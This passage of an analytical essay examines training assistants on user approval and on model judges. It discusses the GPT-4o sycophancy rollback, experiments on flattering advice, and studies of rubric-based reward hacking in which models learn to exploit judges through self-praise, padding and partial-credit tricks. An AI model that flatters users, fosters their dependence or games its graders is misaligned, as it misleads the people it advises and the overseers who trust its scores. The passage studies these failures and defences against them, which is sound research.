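### What restraint costs

In the café example, a developer who trains on single turns gets the generic answer and a total of 1.8, a seventh less than the 2.1 for the clarifying question. Real models have a similar problem. On a test that includes deliberately ambiguous questions, Wu and colleagues' untrained model asked for clarification 16% of the time and GPT-4o 15%, while the trained model did so 53% of the time. The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions, answering clear questions directly in 72% of cases, compared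 with 90% before training.

A prompt can recover some of the loss. On the writing task, telling the untrained model to ask questions raised its similarity score from 32.2 to 35.0. The model trained with multi-turn reward scored 36.8, 5% higher than the prompted one, so the instruction alone provided more than half of the improvement. In the study with people, however, one participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions, and people finished 15.6% faster with the trained one.

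The drawback of MONA is potentially larger, because it rules out every strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, even brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a blunder to experts but helped to win the game. Writing in January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered limited and usually detectable. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

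Limiting optimisation to single turns should do very little harm in the case of the retirement poem. The assistant needs to ask what makes the friend laugh, and a developer can reward that in a single turn with a written criterion for asking when important information is missing. Optimising over a longer period matters more when a person returns every week to talk about a failing marriage. Useful help may mean questioning their account of it for several conversations before they see the point, and training on their approval after each turn would discourage that. But a reward covering all those weeks would also encourage the assistant to make them need the next conversation.

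## Whether users approve of what is good for them

Rewarding an assistant for approval is dangerous mainly if people approve of replies that are bad for them. If they seldom do, a developer can rely on thumbs-up ratings and worry less about the assistant's influence on users, but if they often do, any reward based on satisfaction has to be corrected using some other measure. How often this happens is the main disagreement between people who trust satisfaction and people who don't, and the two groups may also mean different things by "good for them". Philosophers have given three main answers to what makes something good for a person.

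### Three tests of a thumbs-up

Suppose the café user reads the reply that only praises the plan, gives it a thumbs-up and resigns the next day.

According to the pleasure theory, a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant over its whole length. A thumbs-up records only one pleasant moment. The user may go on to enjoy three months of choosing chairs, then spend two years worrying about the rent. To test the rating, a researcher would ask the user at intervals how they feel and compare the answers with those of people who got a different reply.

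On the informed-preference theory, the best thing for a person is whatever they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. One can test the user's thumbs-up by telling them that the café has to sell 50 cups a day just to cover the rent, then asking them to rate the response again. If they withdraw the thumbs-up, it was a mistake. Time matters on this theory only because people tend to learn more of the facts as it passes.

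On the objective-goods theory, some things are good for a person even if they neither want nor enjoy them. The usual candidates include friendship, health, knowledge and achievement. A researcher would check whether the user ended up with more of these goods. The user's opinion, even a well-informed one, is only evidence of this. Someone also has to decide which goods count.

The tests can give different results for the same person. A café owner who loses money, worries constantly and would still do it all again fails the pleasure test but passes the informed-preference test. For the retirement poem, the three tests give nearly the same result. Little is at stake beyond whether the user and the friend enjoy it, so a thumbs-up the morning after the party is good evidence under any of the theories.

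### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

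The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI does not describe a test that removed only the new reward, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

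OpenAI's automatic tests had generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

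The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because a model trained to get users' approval will usually do well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, and it had also used thumbs ratings in the model's reward.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says OpenAI paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy still relies on users' approval, but measures it later. In the second account, OpenAI also commits to blocking a release if testers' impressions are bad enough, even when users like the model.

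Defenders of ratings can answer that users also helped expose the fault. OpenAI watched user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. It isn't clear whether people who had liked single replies grew tired of the flattery or different people complained. Either way, some users disapproved of the model once they saw how it behaved in general, and a thumbs-up on one reply can't show what a user thinks of that general behavior.

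### Advice that takes the user's side

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of flattery better than a release with several changes at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

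In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. They then discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
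| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Willingness to repair is the average of three answers about whether participants should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. For people's own conflicts, it fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. In that message, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

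People also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the experiment on their own conflicts, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair, although it only echoed their own view.

People's ratings of a reply can be only loosely connected to its effect on them. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the texts were the same. Participants rated the quality of the supposedly human reply 0.64 points higher, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to apologise.

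All three experiments compare approval with disapproval, so none of them tests balanced advice. In the live conversations, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done (quoted in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). No Reddit forum had judged these real conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved well, and if the second chatbot made them more willing to apologise, that was no improvement. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from condemnation.

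Whether the approving chatbot was bad for people also depends on the theory. If friendship is an objective good, people who were at fault lost something by becoming less willing to repair the relationship. Under the pleasure theory, the answer depends on how they felt in the following weeks, which the researchers didn't measure. Under the informed-preference theory, it depends on whether people would still rate the chatbot highly once they understood what it was. The researchers could easily have tested this by asking for a second rating at the end, after they told everyone that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance.

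### How Claude's users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies ratings in ordinary use. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values, the researchers had a Claude model assess each conversation's potential for disempowerment. The potential is severe when, for example, an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands over many decisions in different parts of their life.

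Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common kind was a severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

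The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of harm and consistent across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users had taken on a false belief, but far below average when users had acted against their own values. Some users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

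The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, and nobody rated the same reply before and after acting on it, so the ratings can't show that people approve of such help at first and then change their minds. The low ratings are also partly due to the method, because the classifier recognised harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret. People who regretted a message but never told Claude don't appear among these cases. Users chose which conversations to rate and rated each one as a whole, so the data can't show how they would have rated a different reply.

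The result for false beliefs is a problem for hindsight ratings, because users can see the consequences of acting on a reply without learning that the reply was wrong. In a group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories and similar beliefs that the assistant had validated. Many had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, yet most still held the beliefs. Liang and colleagues' shoppers changed their ratings after the purchase because they could see what they had bought. An overly optimistic café owner will likewise find out eventually, when they can't pay the rent, but someone who thinks their colleagues are conspiring against them can treat almost any event as further proof.

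### Where approval is good evidence

These studies looked for problems, so they provide little evidence of how often ratings are right. Anthropic writes in its summary of the research that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the low rates of severe cases are consistent with the claim. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI said thumbs data was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings also rose with the quality of the help in *CollabLLM*, where people were more satisfied and finished their documents sooner with the assistant that asked better questions.

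Users seem to like agreement somewhat better than criticism, but there is some evidence that they value frankness as well. In the experiment with people's own conflicts, participants rated the approving chatbot 0.46 points, or 9%, higher than the disapproving one. This implies that the disapproving chatbot averaged about 5 out of 7, even though it had spent eight turns telling people that they had behaved unacceptably. Most participants who read a critical reply about an imagined dispute also took the criticism seriously enough to admit fault.

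OpenAI's classifier found high satisfaction in self-expression conversations, which could mean that ChatGPT comforts people well or that it tells them what they want to hear.

A developer who overrules the user's approval also needs a judge who is better placed than the user. In the imagined disputes, that judge was a forum of strangers who had read one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues defended this choice after Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University commented on the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. In their response, they accept that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. A good friend takes your side more often than a neutral outsider would, and the friend isn't obviously wrong to do so.

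Sharma and colleagues raise a deeper objection to overruling users, arguing that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own can disempower that person, however good its intentions. The high ratings may even reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, as patients often do to doctors, and the researchers don't consider deference harmful in itself.

The best judge can also depend on the question. OpenAI's testers knew the company's written standards and had used the model for a long time, so they were well placed to notice that it had become too agreeable, but they would have had no special insight into whether a particular user should resign. In a quarrel, the other person knows facts the user doesn't but is not impartial. Relationship advice is therefore among the hardest cases to judge, and Anthropic found sycophancy there more often than in guidance conversations overall.

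### Mistaken ratings, training on them, and harm that users accept

People who warn against users' approval may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that people give good ratings to replies that harm them. The harm comes from the reply, so it would happen even if the developer never looked at the ratings. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 took the user's side in 51% of disputes in which the forum had blamed the user. People who act on such replies may damage a friendship. To support the claim, researchers have to show, by one of the three tests, that the reply was bad for the person.

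Another claim is that training on ratings produces more harmful replies. This can be true even if ratings are mostly right. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up depends on accuracy and flattery as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Frank | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 90% |
| Inaccurate | 50% | 60% |

Accuracy adds 30 points to a rating and flattery only 10, so a study comparing ratings with accuracy would find a strong correlation. Training would still favour the flattering version of every accurate reply. When the model can't become more accurate, because nobody knows whether the café will survive, only flattery can raise the score. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Meng as calling sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of rewards drawn from user preferences.

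Sharma and colleagues tested this claim and got a more reassuring result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 360 prompts, written to invite disempowering replies, 32 times each. A standard reward model, trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, then selected the best reply to each prompt. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The reward model therefore lacked the strong bias that raw thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't make disempowering replies less common either.

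The test is limited because its prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes passing a reply only because it added a phrase such as "but you know best". Choosing among existing replies also has a milder effect than training, as Zhu and colleagues found with their mental-health chatbot. The GPT-4o update is evidence from actual training, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. The two cases suggest that the danger depends heavily on how much other rewards can offset the ratings.

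The remaining claim concerns people who know all the facts and still approve. Suppose a participant learns that the chatbot had instructions to agree, hears the other person's side, and still doesn't want to apologise. On the informed-preference theory, nothing has gone wrong, but on the objective-goods theory, the participant may have lost a friend and be worse off without minding. A developer who trains the assistant to push this person towards an apology is imposing a list of goods that the person has considered and rejected. This is fully paternalistic, and it needs a stronger defence than correcting a rating that the user would withdraw on learning the facts.

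### A study that could settle more of this

No experiment described so far has asked the same people to rate the same personal advice immediately, later, and once they know the facts. Liang and colleagues came closest by collecting ratings before and after a purchase, but they studied only shopping. The British advice trial measured people's well-being after two to three weeks, but it compared personal advice with talk about hobbies, so it can't show whether agreeable advice serves people worse than frank advice.

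A better study would cover several kinds of request, such as personal writing, career advice, health advice, comfort and quarrels. For each kind, volunteers would be assigned at random to an assistant that agrees with them, one that is frank, or one that sets out both sides. They would rate the reply three times:

1. Immediately after the conversation.
2. Some weeks later, when they have had time to act on it.
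3. After the researchers reveal how the assistant was set up and supply missing facts, such as the other person's account of a quarrel.

Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the agreeable assistant's average lead over the frank one in the first, second and third rounds. The researchers would also ask people about their mood at intervals and find out, for example, whether the quarrel had ended.

| Result for one kind of request | What a developer could conclude |
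|---|---|
| d₁, d₂ and d₃ all have the same sign | Immediate ratings are as good a guide as informed ones |
| d₁ is positive, d₂ and d₃ are negative | The reward should wait for later ratings |
| d₁ and d₂ are positive, d₃ is negative | Waiting isn't enough, because users need information that time doesn't supply |
| All three are positive, but friendships or health suffer | Users endorse the outcome, and only a theory of well-being can decide whether it was bad for them |

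With about 390 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing five kinds of request with three assistants would take 15 groups, or about 5,900 people, roughly two and a half times as many as Cheng and colleagues recruited. The study would also have to let some people act on flattering advice for weeks before telling them about the deception. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts and explained the deception at the end of the session. A longer study would also have to keep to fairly minor conflicts, so it would reveal little about the delusions and broken relationships that matter most.

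## Whether model judges stay reliable under training

A developer who doesn't trust users' approval can have a model judge score the answers instead. Developers usually choose a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of ordinary answers. But training favours whatever that judge scores highly, so the answers stop being ordinary. Good agreement at the start is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will do later. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, mentions a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test of judges but produced better models when used for training.

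### How a score parts from quality

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A model judge is biased when it favors features that don't make an answer better, such as length or a confident tone. Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by adding more of these features, and the score doesn't show which has changed.

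Suppose a judge scores drafts of the retirement poem and overrates poems that praise themselves, for example by announcing that no friend ever had a finer tribute. Over-optimisation then develops in stages:

1. The first drafts differ mostly in real quality. Drafts with better jokes score higher, training makes such jokes more frequent, and score and quality rise together.
2. By chance, one draft contains a line of self-praise and beats drafts that are otherwise as good. Training makes such lines more frequent too.
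3. After a while, every draft has the best jokes the model can manage, so the remaining differences in score come mainly from self-praise.
4. In a twelve-line poem, each line of praise replaces a line about the friend. If the praise adds 1 point of bias and the lost line costs 0.5 points of quality, the score rises by 0.5 while the poem gets worse by 0.5.

None of this requires the model to intend to cheat.

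In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how training against one reward model affected the score from a second, "gold" reward model, which they used in place of human judges to represent true quality. As *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their result, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training kept rising.

### Rubric training past its peak

The same thing happens with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, both marked answers to separate test questions. On the medical test, the two scores rose together until about step 240. Claude's score then declined from a peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On the science test, Claude's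 score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. Greater strictness alone would lower Claude's scores throughout, so it can't explain why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how a judge's mistakes accumulate during training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria. The Scale AI researchers then looked only at criteria that GPT-4o-mini had begun to credit in the previous 25 training steps. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

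But a better judge doesn't make up for a poor rubric. Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical answers worse, according to the panel's ratings without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out.

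### The tricks

Most of the tricks are crude. In about a third of the judges' mistakes in the Scale AI study, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only one part of a criterion. For the café, such a judge would accept "check your lease" under a criterion that also requires checking the licensing rules. In another fifth of the mistakes, the answer was on topic but never made the required point. As training went on, answers also grew much longer and contained more false claims.

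*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes how a judge can give answers high scores for claiming to be correct. A model regraded the answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each mark. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted scoring bonuses to study how fast a model learns to exploit them. One judge scored answers normally, and another added a bonus for certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tried each bonus on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It learned sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. On a medical test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

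Each of these figures compares one model's verdict with another's, so none measures the gap between a judge and human raters. The members of Scale AI's panel agree with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. That makes the panel a reasonable substitute for experts in marking single criteria, but it doesn't show that people would agree with its judgments of whole answers.

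### A model that grades its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested an especially hard case, in which the judge is a frozen copy of the model before training. They start from the idea that it is easier to recognise a good story than to write one, so a model can improve by learning from the better of its own drafts. In simplified form, the average gain from letting the judge choose between two drafts is

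gain = difference in quality × (chance that the judge picks the better draft − ½)

If two drafts differ in quality by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the average gain over a random pick is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gain falls to zero if all drafts become alike or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the model finds a kind of story that the judge overrates, the judge may pick the better draft only 40% of the time. The gain is then −0.02, and training makes the stories worse. A frozen judge can't learn to correct this error, and a fixed rubric keeps rewarding the same kind of story at every training step.

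According to the paper, standard self-improvement methods level off or collapse within 50 to 250 steps. The main baseline used a fixed rubric and absolute scores, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Its training reward kept rising, but its win rate against the original model soon levelled off at around 55% to 65%. Its stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray non-English text.

Motwani and colleagues changed both the scoring and the rubric. The judge compares eight stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The rubric starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and gains another every 100 training steps until it has 13. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half. The researchers chose the interval after training models on single criteria and finding that the stories kept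 improving on the criterion used, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps.

With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving past 1,000 steps and won about 75% of comparisons with the original by step 1,300, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The pairwise comparisons seem to have mattered more on this test than the growing rubric. Pairwise comparisons with a fixed rubric gave a win rate of 69.6%, compared with 73.9% for the full method and 57.5% for the baseline. The order of the criteria mattered little, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

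To check the result, three professional annotators with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, with a moderate kappa of 0.55. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the win rate was similar, at 69.3% on one test and 73.9% on another. This is encouraging because the model had trained for over 1,000 steps against a judge no more capable than its starting point.

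But the annotators compared the trained model only with the original, not with the fixed-rubric baseline. The evidence that the new method beats ordinary rubric training therefore comes only from model judges. GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's stories to the baseline's 71.4% of the time. In Alibaba's *Rewarding Creativity*, annotators did compare training methods.

### Judging judges with judges

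Many papers train a model on one judge's verdicts and report gains measured by another judge. Using the same judge for both, as *Rubrics as Rewards* did with GPT-4o-mini on HealthBench, gives the weakest evidence. A different judge is better only if it makes different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which training against judges that reason before giving a verdict produced answers that also fooled the stronger gold judge. The trained model won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses model judges.

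One of the planted tricks, self-praise, produced a similar result. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. The self-praising model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions.

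Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, use no judge in training, so their work is a good test of how far a judge can be trusted when nobody has trained a model to please it. SARL rewards the shape of a model's reasoning. A program splits the reasoning into steps, groups similar steps, such as planning or checking, and links two groups whenever a step in one follows a step in the other. The reward is

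C/2 + 1/(1 + L),

where C measures how tightly neighbouring groups are connected and L is the average number of links between two groups. Three groups that all connect directly have C = 1 and L = 1, and earn the maximum of 1. The quality of the final answer doesn't enter the formula.

On WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users, a small Qwen model's score rose from 29.9 to 40.3 during training. Its answers became shorter, so judge bias toward longer answers can't explain the gain. But the gain shrank when newer judge models rescored the answers.

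| Judge | Gain from SARL (points) | Gain from training on preference labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +10.35 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.93 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +4.36 | −7.98 |

Judges use the scale differently, so points from different judges aren't strictly comparable. SARL still ranked first or second of five models with every judge, so some improvement is likely, but the size of that improvement is much less certain.

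The 34.6% is also weak evidence about requests without an objective criterion. The coding score doubled and the mathematics score rose by 69%, while creative writing rose by 11.8% and information and advice by 9.8%. In mathematics, the researchers could test whether a well-shaped chain of reasoning leads to a correct answer. When they picked the best-shaped of 256 attempts at each competition problem, the original model was right 50% of the time, compared with 23% for a random attempt. Nobody can run that test on a reply meant to comfort someone, because there is no correct answer to check it against. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that automated evaluations don't replace human assessment.

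### Defences and how well they work

Changing the rubric during training helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues removed random criteria at each step so that no single trick would raise the score every time. With about half of the criteria removed, Claude's score on the science test averaged 57.4% late in training, versus 50.4% for the ordinary run. The largest gain on the medical test was 3 points. Scores on the science test still fell 16.4 points from their peak, versus 21.5 without the change, so the method slows over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. Motwani and colleagues tried something similar on stories, and the win rate rose on one test and fell on another.

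The same figures are good evidence for early stopping. The ordinary science run had reached 67.5% near step 200, ten points above what the run with the changing rubric achieved later. That peak is slightly overstated because it is the best of many measurements, but the difference is large. However, it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising.

Scale AI's researchers propose a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. But the signal can't detect a faulty rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until training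 ended, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

Another common remedy is to use several judges, which works best when their mistakes are independent. In the Scale AI study, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two judges' mistakes were split among the different kinds in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a trick that fools one judge will often fool another.

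Human spot checks should catch the crude tricks. A random sample of 50 answers will almost certainly include a trick that appears in 10% of them, but the chance falls to about 39% if the trick appears in only 1%. In five of the six runs where the model exploited a planted bonus, its use of the trick rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, so someone who read 50 answers every 100 steps would have a good chance of noticing. A model can do some of this reading. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that inspects training logs, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that it flagged all six runs. But planted tricks are easier to recognise than a slightly wrong dose, or advice to a café owner that leaves out their living costs.

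### The human evaluation that is missing

To find out whether a judge stays reliable, researchers would have people rate answers from several points in the same training run. At each point t, raters and judges would compare the trained model's answers with the original's, without knowing which is which. The quantity of interest is

G(t) = the judge's win rate for the trained model − people's win rate for it

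If G stays roughly constant, the judge may be biased, but training isn't exploiting it. If G grows, the model is learning to exploit the judge. The researchers should calculate G for both the training judge and a judge from another company, which would show how far a second model can replace human raters. At the last point, raters should also directly compare models trained with fixed rubrics to models trained with changing ones.

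About 350 pairs for each task at each point in training would be enough to reliably detect a fall in people's win rate from 70% to 60%. Testing stories, advice and emotional support at five points, with three raters per pair, would take 15,750 judgments, roughly ten times as many as Motwani and colleagues collected.

The raters shouldn't see the rubric, or they will probably reward answers that only superficially meet its criteria, as the judge does. To rate advice, they also need time and the relevant facts, such as how many cups the café must sell to cover its costs, because a model trained to score well with a model judge may also write answers that impress a hurried person.
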